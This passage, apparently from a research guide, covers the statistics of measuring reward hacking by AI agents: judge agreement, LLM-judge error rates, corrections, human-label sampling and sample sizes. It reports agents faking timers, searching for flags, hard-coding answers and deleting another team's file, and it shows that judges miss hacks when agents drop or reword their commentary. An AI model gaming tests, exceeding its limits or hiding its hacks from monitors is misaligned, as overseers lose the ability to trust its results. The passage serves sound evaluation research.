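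Kappa can also be low because hacks are rare. Suppose two readers each flag two of 100 episodes. If they flag one episode in common, they agree on 98 episodes, but kappa is only 0.49. If they flag none in common, they still agree on 96, and kappa is −0.02. *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* reports that Gemini-3-Flash's kappa with human annotators was 0.85 for one type of violation and close to zero for two others, and attributes the low values largely to the rarity of violations. But most of the disagreements were in runs with exceptionally long logs, so rarity was probably not the only problem. Along with kappa, studies should publish how many episodes both readers flagged, how many only one flagged, and how many neither did.

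Agreement also tends to fall when readers must label smaller details. In *The Saturation Trap and the Subjectivity of Intervention Timing* (2026), three annotators used the same rubric to decide at which of 56 agent actions someone should intervene. They flagged 8, 6 and 15 actions, with none flagged by all three. Pairwise kappas were 0.35, 0.09 and −0.18. Deciding when to intervene is different from identifying a hack, but readers who count hacked steps must make similarly fine distinctions. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) found that its automated verifier agreed with people less about the agent's process than about the outcome, and attributed this to process being more subjective to judge.

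### Why agreement is not accuracy

If two judges both overlook deleted files, they will agree about the log-reading agent's stored answers and both be wrong. Judges that share instructions are especially likely to share mistakes. A third model, GLM-5.2, agreed with BaitBench's original judges on 93.5% and 96.4% of runs, but it used the same instructions. Its agreement shows that different models apply those instructions similarly, but not that the instructions are right.

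Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels on 31 mostly difficult cases. After they excluded cases that the human or either judge called unclear, 25 remained, and each judge matched the human on 19 (76%). The judges agreed with each other on 23 of the 25, but the human disagreed with their shared verdict on five of those. Because the cases were deliberately hard, 76% is not an estimate of the judges' accuracy on ordinary runs.

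The exclusions also affect the rate, which would be 61% (19 of 31) if all six excluded cases counted as mismatches and 81% (25 of 31) if they all counted as matches. *Hippo* (2026) made similar exclusions when it checked a judge on 200 transcripts of agents using websites. It dropped five cases on which two annotators disagreed and one that was inconclusive, then reported that the judge matched the human labels on 183 of the remaining 194. The effect is small because only 3% of the cases were dropped, but excluding disputed cases removes some of the hardest ones.

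A benchmark for judges can become too easy if it leaves out disputed cases. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (2026), three software engineers reviewed generated transcripts and rejected about 19% of them, more often in the more subjective categories of hack. The final dataset excludes the rejected transcripts, so a judge that does well on it may do worse on disputed cases.

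### Labelling disputed cases

Researchers should write the rules for what counts as reward hacking before anyone labels the main episodes, using pilot transcripts to find likely disputes. If a new kind of dispute comes up later, they can settle it without knowing which arm the episode belongs to, then apply the decision to every episode, including those already labelled.

It also helps to record what the agent did separately from what it told the user. Gomez scored the two separately and found that agents often noticed a problem without reporting it. Their visible reasoning or code comments raised a concern about the tests in 797 of 1,800 episodes, but their submitted answers did so in only 213. (Reporting a broken test is also different from admitting to a hard-coded answer, so a study may need a label for each.)

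Three of the cases above could be recorded like this:

| Case | Act | Disclosed to the user? | What remains unclear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special case added to satisfy a faulty test | Shipped | No | Whether the rules allow it |
| Stored answers, explained in the final message | Shipped | Yes | Nothing, if the rule covers acts alone |
| Forbidden answers used to compare models but absent from the submission | Attempted | No | Whether they affected the choice of model |

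An "unclear" label lets readers avoid guessing, but without a strict definition they will also use it for cases that are merely tedious to check. BaitBench's judges could use it only when the evidence was contradictory or critically incomplete. Asking readers to say whether the rule, the intent or the evidence is unclear would also show researchers what to fix.

Two people should read each disputed episode independently, and a third should decide where they differ. The study should keep the original labels, because the final ones don't show how much the readers disagreed. Grades of severity can also help, as when Gabor and colleagues put heuristics in a category between honest work and hacking. Readers should record their confidence separately from severity, whereas SWE-Marathon's suspicion score combines the two.

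### Reporting both bounds

Some episodes will remain unclear after all this. Suppose a study runs 100 episodes per arm, and readers find 12 clear hacks and 8 unclear cases without the countermeasure, and 7 clear hacks and 10 unclear cases with it. Whether the countermeasure reduced hacking depends on how many of the unclear cases in each arm were hacks.

| Unclear cases without the countermeasure | Unclear cases with it | Hack rates | Change | 95% interval for the change |
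|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | All honest | 12% and 7% | Falls 5 points | Rise of 3 to fall of 13 |
| All hacks | All hacks | 20% and 17% | Falls 3 points | Rise of 8 to fall of 14 |
| All honest | All hacks | 12% and 17% | Rises 5 points | Rise of 15 to fall of 5 |
| All hacks | All honest | 20% and 7% | Falls 13 points | Fall of 4 to fall of 22 |

Only the last row shows a statistically significant reduction, and it depends on the assumption most favourable to the countermeasure. Dropping the unclear cases would give rates of 13.0% and 7.8%, but this also involves an assumption, that hacks are as common among the unclear cases as among the clear ones in the same arm.

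In general, let c₀ and u₀ be the numbers of clear hacks and unclear cases without the countermeasure, c₁ and u₁ the numbers with it, and n the number of episodes in each arm. The reduction in the hack rate then lies between

(c₀ − c₁ − u₁) / n and (c₀ + u₀ − c₁) / n.

Here the bounds on the reduction are −5 and +13 percentage points, where a negative value is a rise. The study could report: "Clear hacks fell from 12% to 7%. Depending on the unclear cases, the true change in this sample was between a rise of 5 points and a fall of 13. Allowing for chance as well, the data are compatible with anything from a rise of 15 points to a fall of 22." These bounds assume the clear labels are correct, and errors in those labels need a separate correction.

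The extreme cases may be unlikely. If the same share of unclear cases are hacks in both arms, the rate falls by 3 to 5 points, depending on that share. The improvement disappears only if the shares differ considerably. For instance, if 4 of the 8 unclear cases without the countermeasure were hacks, 9 of the 10 with it would have to be. That could happen if the agent learned to disguise its hacks in response to the countermeasure, so equal shares are a safer assumption for a hardened environment than for a penalty based on a monitor.

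Running more episodes narrows the range due to chance but not the gap between the bounds, which is (u₀ + u₁) / n, or 18 points here. If the share of unclear cases stays the same, the gap will be just as wide with 10,000 episodes per arm. Resolving unclear cases narrows the gap. For example, if a third reader read the 18 unclear transcripts and settled 14 of them, the gap would shrink to 4 points.

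## Checking the judges and paying for human labels

In most large studies, a language model assigns the labels, and researchers can measure its error rate on transcripts that people have already labelled. Published results range from a judge that caught 87% of hacks while flagging 5% of transcripts without hacks to one that did worse than chance.

### How well judges detect hacks

METR built its MALT dataset from 10,919 transcripts, and people reviewed 2,690 of them. The reviewed transcripts include 103 hacks that agents committed without any instruction to do so. Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026), in *Terminal Wrench*, collected far more by telling agents to look for ways around the scoring program. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* trained a small detector on part of that collection. For *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis*, which introduced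 a benchmark called TRACE, a language model wrote 517 transcripts and engineers checked them. Zheng and colleagues tested a judge on transcripts that three annotators had reviewed. (Their published percentages fit a sample of 40 hacked and 40 honest transcripts.)

| Source | Hacks in the test | Judge | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR | 103, from ordinary evaluations | GPT-5 | Caught 87%, with 5% false positives |
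| Bercovich and colleagues | 3,632, committed on request | GPT-5.4 | Caught 62%, with 5% false positives |
| *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* | 223, from the same collection | Small trained model | Caught 83%, with 5% false positives |
| *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* | 268, written by a model | GPT-5.2 | "Detection rate" of 45% to 63% |
| Zheng and colleagues | 40, from public agent runs | Claude Opus 5 | Caught 35%, with 62.5% false positives |

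Where the table gives a false positive rate of 5%, the judge gave each transcript a suspicion score, and the researchers chose the threshold for flagging it. METR chose 5% because its staff could check about that many false alarms during an evaluation.

TRACE's detection rate is a different measure, a macro F1 score. It averages how well the judge identifies hacked transcripts and how well it identifies honest ones, counting both misses and false flags. On TRACE's mix of transcripts, a coin toss would score about 50%. GPT-5.2 scored 45% when it read transcripts one at a time and 63% when it could compare several at once. A judge that never accused an honest agent and caught only one hack in eight would also score 45%. Claude Opus 4.5 made no false accusations but caught very few hacks.

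The hacks also differed in how hard they were to find. TRACE asked the model that wrote its transcripts for hacks subtle enough to require careful reading over several turns, and for honest transcripts that took effort to recognise as honest. METR found its hacks through unusual scores, keyword searches and automated classification. A hack that earned an ordinary score and used none of the keywords was less likely to enter the dataset, so the 87% is probably too high for hacks in general. The 95% interval for 103 hacks is also wide, from about 80% to 94%.

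Judges can miss even blatant hacks. In one MALT transcript, the agent replaced the clock function so that its program seemed to run a thousand times faster. The judge, o4-mini, gave the transcript a suspicion score of zero, with the explanation that the agent had not manipulated any timers.

Judges also depend heavily on what agents write about their own work. Bercovich and colleagues showed GPT-5.4 three versions of the same hacks, with the same commands and outputs in each. With the agent's original comments, it caught 82% of the hacks at a 5% false positive rate. It caught 62% after a model had reworded the comments to remove explicit references to hacking, and 44% with the comments deleted.

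This seems to conflict with METR's finding that hiding an agent's reasoning made little difference, but METR left the agent's other messages in place, whereas Bercovich and colleagues deleted all the agent's commentary. METR also had few hacked transcripts with visible reasoning to test this on.

Zheng and colleagues' judge labelled only 36.4% of transcripts correctly. They conclude that a transcript alone does not contain enough information, but it seems more likely that the judge and the annotators applied different rules. The annotators counted failed exploits as hacks, for example, and the judge may have excused them when it saw a score of zero. The judge did have less information. It saw the task, the transcript and the final score, but not the records kept by the machine that ran the evaluation, and the annotators often used the scoring code and the reward records to settle a label.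 But a judge without enough information should guess, and get about 50% right. Guessing would label 29 or fewer of 80 transcripts correctly only about 1% of the time.

Zheng and colleagues' own system, which also uses the machine's records, was right in 96% of the cases where it gave a verdict. That test used a different set of runs, and the system gave no verdict in 18 of the 144 cases. Counting those as errors lowers the figure to 84%.

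The small detector caught 83% of hacked transcripts, compared with 71% for GPT-5.4 in a rerun on the same collection. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* estimates, without measuring, that the detector costs about $0.000001 per transcript, a ten-thousandth of the language model's $0.01. But the detector relies even more on the agent's wording. Removing the agent's commentary cut its catch rate to 8.5%, and a version trained without commentary caught only 23%. When a model rewrote 30 hacked transcripts in neutral language, 7 escaped detection. The detector could help choose which transcripts people read first, but it would be a poor way to compare agents that describe their work differently.

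### Long transcripts

TRACE's transcripts average 26 messages, while the median SWE-Marathon episode had 2,347 steps. A judge that does well on TRACE may do much worse on episodes as long as SWE-Marathon's.

In their Cybench audit, Kouremetis and colleagues read several hundred transcripts by hand and found that their judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, missed more cheating in transcripts of over 100 messages. For example, it overlooked cases where the agent searched the whole disk for the flag at around step 200. They don't report how much sensitivity fell, but their average transcript had about 111 messages, so the problem affected a large part of the study.

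They responded by building an audit with four stages:

1. The judge reads the whole transcript and cites evidence for its verdict.
2. A program searches for fixed patterns, such as the name of a hacking competition in a web search or a command that opens a flag file. It flags too much on purpose.
3. The judge looks again at any action that only the program flagged. The same command can be cheating on the agent's own machine and legitimate as part of an attack on the target server.
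4. A person settles the remaining disagreements and checks verdicts in which the judge had only medium confidence.

The program checks step 200 the same way it checks step 2, which makes up for the judge's main weakness. But if neither the judge nor the program flags an episode, the audit counts it as honest. A new kind of cheating that occurs deep in a transcript and matches none of the program's patterns would get past both. People have to read some unflagged episodes to learn how often this happens.

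METR's monitors instead read a transcript in chunks, each of which repeats the first five messages as a reminder of the task. This keeps each passage short, but a judge could miss a hack that the agent prepares in one chunk and uses in another. More chunks also give a judge more chances to raise a false alarm, so researchers should measure both missed hacks and false alarms on transcripts as long as those in the study.

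### What errors do to a hack rate

Let θ be the true hack rate, s the judge's sensitivity and f its false positive rate. The judge flags a share s of the hacked episodes and a share f of the honest ones, so the share it flags overall is

p = θs + (1 − θ)f.

Suppose s is 85% and f is 5%, close to METR's best result, and a countermeasure cuts the true hack rate from 2% to 1%. Without the countermeasure the judge flags

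0.02 × 0.85 + 0.98 × 0.05 = 6.6%

of episodes, and with it

0.01 × 0.85 + 0.99 × 0.05 = 5.8%.

A countermeasure that halves hacking therefore appears to reduce it by only 12%. This underestimate comes mostly from false alarms rather than missed hacks. False alarms make up nearly five points of each measured rate, and the countermeasure doesn't affect them.

The false alarms also add noise. With 1,000 episodes per arm and perfect labels, the difference of 1 point would have a standard error of 0.54 points. With the judge's labels, the difference would be 0.8 points with a standard error of 1.08 points, so the study would need about six times as many episodes to measure the reduction equally well.

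If researchers know s and f, they can undo the bias. Collecting the terms in θ gives p = f + θ(s − f), and therefore

θ = (p − f) / (s − f).

In the example, (0.066 − 0.05) / 0.80 recovers the true rate of 2%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction for medical screening in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for language-model judges.

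The correction does not remove the noise, and it adds some of its own because s and f are estimates. If they come from m₁ hacked and m₀ honest transcripts that people have labelled, and the judge reads n episodes in the study, Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate as approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + θ² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)².

The standard error is the square root of this. For a true rate of 2% in 1,000 episodes, it depends on the labels as follows.

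| What the researchers have | Standard error of the hack rate |
|---|---|
| Perfect labels | 0.44 points |
| The judge, with s and f known exactly | 0.98 points |
| The judge, with s and f estimated from 103 hacked and 1,014 honest transcripts | 1.3 points |
| The judge, with s and f estimated from 100 hacked and 200 honest transcripts | 2.1 points |

In the last row, the standard error is larger than the hack rate. Almost all of the added uncertainty comes from f, the false positive rate. An error of one percentage point in f moves the corrected hack rate by more than a point, while an error of ten points in the sensitivity moves it by only about a quarter of a point. When hacks are rare, researchers should therefore spend most of their validation budget on honest transcripts. In this example, the best split under the variance formula is about 30 honest transcripts for every hacked one.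 The corrected rate can be negative if the judge flags fewer than 5% of episodes.

Lee and colleagues also ask when a corrected judge is better than human labels alone. Suppose people can label a fixed number of randomly chosen episodes. They can use those labels to estimate s and f and have the judge read the remaining episodes, or report the hack rate in the episodes they labelled. With a 2% hack rate and the error rates above, the corrected judge's estimate has about twice the standard error of the human estimate, even if the judge reads an unlimited number of episodes. For the judge to do better, its false positive rate would have to be about 1% or less.

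The correction is more attractive when someone else has already paid for the labels. The validation set can have a different hack rate from the study, so a collection rich in hacks would work, but the judge must have the same error rates on both. The results above give little reason to expect that. GPT-5.4's sensitivity to a single set of hacks ranged from 44% to 82%, depending only on the agent's comments. Researchers therefore need labels from their own tasks and agents, and preferably from each arm.

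### When the errors differ between arms

If the judge makes the same errors in both arms, the measured difference is on average too small but has the right sign. If the errors differ between arms, the measured difference can have the wrong sign.

Suppose a countermeasure leaves the hacking rate at 10% but makes agents stop commenting on what they do. With Bercovich and colleagues' figures, the judge's sensitivity would fall from 62% to 44%. At a false positive rate of 5%, the judge would flag 10.7% of episodes without the countermeasure and 8.9% with it, a false improvement of 1.8 points. If researchers corrected both rates using the original 62% sensitivity, they would estimate hacking rates of 10% and 6.8%. The correction would increase the false improvement to 3.2 points because it divides the difference by the sensitivity minus the false positive rate, which is 0.57 here.

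Few countermeasures would silence an agent completely, but several could change what the judge sees:

- **More open agents.** When *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* examined judges' mistakes, it found that they often excused a hack if the agent had been frank about it or the user had accepted the result. A countermeasure that encourages disclosure could therefore reduce the number of flags without reducing the number of hacks.
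- **Different hacks.** In Kouremetis and colleagues' study, episodes with cheating by web search fell from 161 under the baseline prompt to 25 under the strictest one, while episodes in which the agent probed the evaluation's own files rose from 15 to 20. A judge that is good at spotting web searches and bad at spotting a file search at step 200 would be less sensitive in the second group.
- **More talk about cheating.** An agent that has just read a warning may discuss the forbidden shortcut before working honestly, and the judge may take the discussion for guilt. In *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, GPT-5.4's median suspicion score was 0.05 for ordinary honest transcripts and 0.94 for transcripts of agents that had orders to hack but earned no reward by hacking. Some of those agents had probably tried and failed, so the high scores were not all mistakes.

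When hacks are rare, a small change in the judge's false positive rate can reverse a result. In the earlier example, the countermeasure cut the true hacking rate from 2% to 1%. If it also raised the judge's false positive rate from 5% to 6%, the judge would flag 6.8% of episodes with the countermeasure and 6.6% without it. The countermeasure would then appear to increase hacking slightly, even though it halved the true rate.

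Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found such a reversal in real data. Two language models answered biology exam questions, and a judge decided which answers were correct. The first model was actually more accurate by 4.8 percentage points. The judge was poor at grading that model's answers, with an s − f (Youden's J) of 0.09, compared with 0.38 for the other model's.

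| Method | Estimated lead of the more accurate model | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw verdicts | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction shared by both models | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| A separate correction for each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Prediction-powered inference | +14.9 points | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The shared correction gave a more misleading answer than no correction. Separate corrections removed the false confidence but left an interval too wide to use. Only prediction-powered inference, which combines the judge's labels with human ones, got the direction right, but its interval still excluded the true lead.

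Fiedler recommends that studies estimate J separately for each model and report the difference with a confidence interval. An interval that excludes zero is a reason not to share a correction between models, but an interval that includes zero doesn't prove that sharing is safe. The check is especially weak when hacks are rare. With 20 human-labelled hacks in each arm and a judge sensitivity of around 85%, the 95% interval for the difference in sensitivity extends about 22 points either way, so the check could easily miss a loss of sensitivity large enough to explain a modest improvement.

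Judge error is less likely to explain a large drop in measured hacking than a small one. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, used GPT-5.6 Sol to judge attacks on scoring programs before and after automated repairs. An attack counted if it earned the reward and the judge confirmed that it was a hack. Claude Opus 5's success rate, without hints about known exploits, fell from 69.9% to 12.1%. For judge error alone to explain that fall, the judge would have had to start missing more than four-fifths of the hacks it would previously have confirmed.

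### What human labels cost

The safest way to correct a judge's errors is to have people read transcripts from both arms, which takes time. TRACE's three reviewers earned $20 an hour and rated how hard each transcript was to assess, where 2 meant a few minutes, 3 about 15 minutes and 4 half an hour or more. The average rating was 2.5, which suggests roughly ten minutes and a little over $3 per transcript.

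Those transcripts were short, and a six-hour episode would take longer to read. The budgets below assume one hour per transcript at the same $20 wage. The hour is not a published figure, and reviewers with specialist knowledge may well cost several times as much. For comparison, Zheng and colleagues' automated audit cost $5 to $10 per run, including its language-model reviewers.

If 20 of 1,000 episodes contain hacks, a judge with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate would flag 17 of the 20 and also 49 of the 980 honest episodes. Only about a quarter of its 66 flags would be correct.

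| What people read | Transcripts | Cost | Hacks found, on average | Average estimate of the hack rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 1,000 | $20,000 | 20 | 2.0% | 0.44 points |
| Flagged episodes only | 66 | $1,320 | 17 | 1.7% | 0.41 points |
| Flagged episodes and 200 of the rest | 266 | $5,320 | 17.6 | 2.0% | 0.55 points |
| 266 episodes at random, ignoring the judge | 266 | $5,320 | 5.3 | 2.0% | 0.86 points |

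Having reviewers read only the flagged episodes removes all 49 false alarms for about a fifteenth of the cost of reading everything. The resulting hack rate is too low, but the relative reduction is still right if the judge's sensitivity is the same in both arms. In an arm with 10 hacks, reviewers would confirm 8.5 on average, half of the 17 confirmed in an arm with 20. Reviewers can't check whether the sensitivity is the same, because they don't read the episodes the judge passed.

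Adding a random sample of the unflagged episodes fills that gap. Statisticians call this two-stage sampling: the judge sorts every episode cheaply, and people then read all of one group and part of the other. Each unflagged episode that people read has to stand for several they did not. With 200 of the 934 unflagged episodes in the sample, each one represents 934/200, or 4.67 episodes. If reviewers confirm 17 hacks among the flagged episodes and find k in the sample, the estimated total is

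17 + 4.67k.

On average this gives the correct 20, whatever the judge's error rates, though a worse judge makes the estimate less precise. The method therefore suits comparisons between arms, because a countermeasure can't, on average, produce a false improvement by changing how agents describe their hacks.

Any single estimate can still be off. The sample has a 48% chance of containing none of the three missed hacks, which gives an estimate of 1.7%, and a 40% chance of containing one, which gives 2.2%. If reviewers find none, the judge may still have missed some. Even if it had missed six, a sample of 200 would contain none of them about 23% of the time.

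Researchers can improve the sample by reading more of the episodes where the judge is likely to fail. Suppose 300 of the 934 unflagged transcripts are very long, and reviewers read 150 of those and 50 of the 634 shorter ones. Each hack they find in a long transcript then counts as 2, and each one in a shorter transcript counts as 12.7. If all three missed hacks are in long transcripts, this split roughly halves the error from sampling the unflagged episodes. If the guess about length is wrong, a single hack found in a shorter transcript adds nearly 13 to the estimated total.

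The weights work only if the researchers know each episode's chance of selection. A reviewer who picks transcripts that look interesting may find more hacks, but nobody can calculate how many episodes each transcript represents. Reviewers should also read flagged and unflagged transcripts in mixed order, so that the judge's verdict doesn't influence their labels. All of these figures assume the reviewers are right, which is doubtful in disputed cases.

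### Combining human and judge labels

Prediction-powered inference is useful when people have labelled a simple random sample and the judge has labelled everything. In Fiedler's notation, slightly simplified, the version called PPI++ estimates the hack rate as

human rate in the sample + λ × (judge's rate in all episodes − judge's rate in the sample).

Suppose people read 200 of the 1,000 episodes and find five hacks, or 2.5%. The judge flags 8% of that sample but only 6.6% of all the episodes. The sample therefore seems to contain a larger share of suspicious episodes than the full set, so the human rate is probably a little high. The number λ sets how much of the 1.4-point difference to subtract from the human rate. With λ = 0, the estimate stays at 2.5%, and the judge has no effect. With λ = 1, as in the original method, the estimate drops by the full 1.4 points to 1.1%.

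The best value depends on how closely the judge's labels follow the human ones. For a large batch of episodes it is approximately

λ = θ(1 − θ)(s − f) / [p(1 − p)],

which is 0.25 here, giving an estimate of 2.15%. The value is low because three-quarters of the judge's flags are false alarms. As the judge gets worse, λ approaches zero and the method falls back on the human labels, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction divides by a number that approaches zero and becomes unstable.

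Prediction-powered inference helps only a little when hacks are rare. With 266 human labels, it reduces the standard error from 0.86 to about 0.79 points, while two-stage sampling reduces it to 0.55 with the same amount of reading. A random sample of 266 episodes contains about five hacks, which is too few for any formula to compensate. Two-stage sampling directs reviewers to the 66 episodes that contain most of the hacks. Its advantage shrinks when hacks are common, because a random sample then contains plenty of them.

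Prediction-powered inference also needs human labels from the same population as the study. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if the hack rate in the labelled set differs from the rate in the episodes under study. This would rule out using labels from a collection with a high hack rate, such as MALT. In a countermeasure study, each arm needs its own random sample of episodes for humans to label.

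Whichever method they use, researchers should publish the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate for each arm, with intervals, and the number of human labels used to estimate them. Fiedler also asks them to state which sources of random error the intervals cover. An interval can be far too narrow if it reflects only the number of episodes and treats the judge's error rates as known.

For the countermeasure that cuts hacking from 2% to 1%, two-stage sampling in both arms would require reading 266 transcripts in one arm and about 258 in the other, for a total of roughly $10,500. The estimated reduction of 1 point would have a standard error of 0.68 points. Reading all 2,000 transcripts would cost $40,000 and lower the standard error only to 0.54 points, so the 95% interval would still include zero.

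## How many episodes are needed to detect a reduction

Even with perfect labels, 1,000 episodes per arm are too few to distinguish a 2% hack rate from a 1% rate. Before running the study, researchers can calculate how many episodes they need.

### The sample-size formula

Let p₀ be the hack rate without the countermeasure, p₁ the rate with it, and n the number of independent episodes in each arm. The measured difference has a standard error of

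√([p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / n).

At the usual 5% level, a difference is significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. If the true difference were exactly that large, the measured one would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. For 80% power, the true difference has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in all. Setting p₀ − p₁ equal to 2.80 standard errors and solving for n gives

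n = 7.85 × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₀ − p₁)²,

where 7.85 is the square of 2.80 before rounding. For a fall from 10% to 5%, the bracket is 0.1375 and the divisor 0.0025, so n is about 430.

Desai and colleagues say that a single SWE-Marathon episode can cost hundreds of dollars and a full sweep tens of thousands. If a full sweep means all 1,300 episodes, the average cost per episode is between $8 and $77. The table gives the cost of both arms at $50 an episode, which is within that range, and at $200, for unusually expensive tasks. The last column assumes a judge with 85% sensitivity and a 5% false positive rate instead of perfect labels.

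| Hack rate | Episodes per arm | Cost at $50 | Cost at $200 | Episodes per arm with the judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% to 25% | 55 | $5,500 | $22,000 | 85 |
| 20% to 10% | 200 | $20,000 | $80,000 | 340 |
| 10% to 5% | 430 | $43,000 | $172,000 | 960 |
| 5% to 2.5% | 900 | $90,000 | $360,000 | 2,900 |
| 2% to 1% | 2,300 | $230,000 | $920,000 | 14,000 |

When hacks are rare, detecting a halving of the hack rate takes about 47/p₀ episodes per arm. The arm without the countermeasure therefore has to contain about 47 hacks, whatever the rate, so a lower rate requires more episodes.

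The size of the reduction matters as much as the starting rate. A study needs about 2,000 episodes per arm to detect a fall from 10% to 7.5%, but only about 100 to detect a fall from 10% to 1%.

A study that is too small can also exaggerate the effect it finds. Suppose the true rate falls from 10% to 5% and each arm has 100 episodes. The standard error is 3.7 points, so the measured fall must exceed about 7.3 points to be significant. The study has a 27% chance of finding such a fall, which would overstate the true 5-point reduction by at least about 45%. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) cites a 2020 paper by Card and colleagues that documented both low power and exaggerated effects in language-processing benchmarks.

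Testing several countermeasures again increases the number of episodes needed, because each comparison is another chance of a false positive. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing models, corrects for this with Holm's procedure, which tests the smallest of k p-values against a threshold of 5% divided by k. With five countermeasures, that threshold is 1%, which raises the 7.85 in the formula to 11.7 and the episodes per arm from 430 to about 640.

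### The cost of judge errors

The judge does the most damage at low rates. It turns true rates of 2% and 1% into measured rates of 6.6% and 5.8%, so the formula gives

7.85 × (0.0616 + 0.0546) / 0.008² ≈ 14,000.

The Rogan–Gladen correction does not lower this number, since it enlarges the difference and its standard error by the same factor.

Having people check the flagged episodes does lower it. Without the false alarms, the measured rates are 1.7% and 0.85%, and the study needs about 2,700 episodes per arm. Reviewers would have to read about 340 transcripts, which costs $6,800 at the earlier assumption of $20 each. The alternative is to run more than 11,000 extra episodes in each arm. (As before, this works only if the judge is equally sensitive in both arms.)

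### When there are few hacks or none

The formula relies on a normal approximation, which is inaccurate when hacks are few. If a study finds no hacks, the usual standard error is zero and the confidence interval runs from 0% to 0%. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) cites evidence that such intervals are unreliable for evaluations of a few hundred items or fewer. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) cites a position paper with the same warning in its title.

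For a count of zero, the correct limit is easy to derive. If the true hack rate is p, the chance of seeing no hacks in n independent episodes is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit is the rate at which that chance drops to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −3.0, as in the rule of three used earlier. By that rule, if 300 episodes contain no hacks, the true rate is probably below 1%. This limit is one-sided. A two-sided 95% interval allows only a 2.5% chance of error at each end, which changes the 3 to 3.7 and the limit to 1.2%.

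The same reasoning gives an exact interval, also called a Clopper–Pearson interval, for any number of hacks. Its upper limit is the hack rate at which the observed number or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, and its lower limit is the rate at which the observed number or more would. For one hack in 125 episodes, the exact interval runs from 0.02% to 4.4%. The normal formula gives −0.8% to 2.4%, which includes impossible negative rates and understates the upper limit. Exact intervals are usually a little wider than necessary, but that is a smaller problem than the normal formula's errors.

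These upper limits are higher when the detector misses some hacks. If it catches a share s of hacks and finds none in n episodes, the upper limit on the true rate is about 3/(ns). With 300 episodes, that limit is 1.2% if the detector catches 85% of hacks and 2% if it catches 50%. False alarms complicate the calculation further. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Feng and colleagues have shown how to calibrate an imperfect judge to certify that a failure rate is below a chosen tolerance.

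The upper limit also depends on whether the calculation counts episodes or tasks. No hack succeeded in any of SWE-Marathon's 1,300 episodes, which by the rule of three puts the success rate below about 0.23%. But those episodes cover only 20 tasks, and a hole in a task's scoring code is present in every attempt at that task. For new tasks built in the same way, the count to use is therefore zero out of 20. By the exact formula, up to 14% of such tasks could have a hole that these agents would exploit.

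### Gray Swan's tracker

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI safety company Gray Swan in December 2026, shows how this applies to very low published rates. Its reward-hacking benchmark covers 20 models and puts OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 0.8%. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and runs each variant five times. The benchmark also counts agents that overstep a boundary. In one case, an agent that had to free up space in a shared cache deleted a file another team was using.

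The 25 scenarios cannot all have had five runs each. That would make 125 runs, and although one hack in 125 is exactly 0.8%, the other scores do not fit. GPT-6.2 Sol's 1.1%, for example, would be 1.4 hacks. Gray Swan defines the score as the mean of the 25 scenario rates, so 1.1% is possible if some scenarios have several variants and therefore more runs. One hack in five runs of one scenario and one in 15 runs of another, with none elsewhere, would give a mean of 1.07%.

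So GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.8% might come from one hack in five runs of a single scenario, or two in ten, and the total number of runs is probably more than 125. If it came from one hack in 125 runs, the exact interval above would apply, and the true rate could be five times the published rate.

Faisal gives Claude Opus 5.5 a score of 4.1% with an interval of 1.2% to 7.8%, which is about the width expected from 140 independent runs. At that sample size, the ranking of the best models is very uncertain. With 125 runs each, scores of 4% and 0.8% would mean five hacks and one, and two models equally likely to hack would split six hacks at least that unevenly about a fifth of the time. Chance can't explain the difference between GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, which scored 62.8%.

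If a countermeasure halved the rate of reward hacking, detecting the reduction would take about 36 independent episodes per arm with Gemini 3.8 Flash and about 5,800 with GPT-6.2 Astra.

### Repeated attempts at the same task

All these sample sizes assume that episodes are independent, but attempts at the same task tend to turn out alike. Let r be the correlation between two attempts at the same task, with each attempt labeled 1 if the agent hacked and 0 if it was honest. Then r is 0 if the agent is equally likely to hack on every task, and 1 if its attempts at any given task always have the same outcome. An agent that hacks 85% of the time on half of the tasks and 15% of the time on the other half has an r of about 0.5.

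Suppose the agent attempts a task m times and each label has variance v. The variance of the total number of hacks is the sum of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each equal to rv:

mv + m(m − 1)rv = mv × [1 + (m − 1)r].

Independent episodes would have a variance of mv. The factor in brackets, called the design effect, is how many times more episodes the study needs because of clustering. With five attempts per task and r = 0.5, it is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, so 100 episodes provide as much information as 33 independent ones. A study that needs 430 independent episodes per arm would have to run about 1,300.

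SWE-Marathon used this design, with five attempts at each of 20 tasks for every combination of model and agent software. Desai and colleagues calculated their error bars as if all 100 episodes were independent. The value of r in their data is unknown, but if it were 0.5, the correct error bars would be 1.7 times as long.

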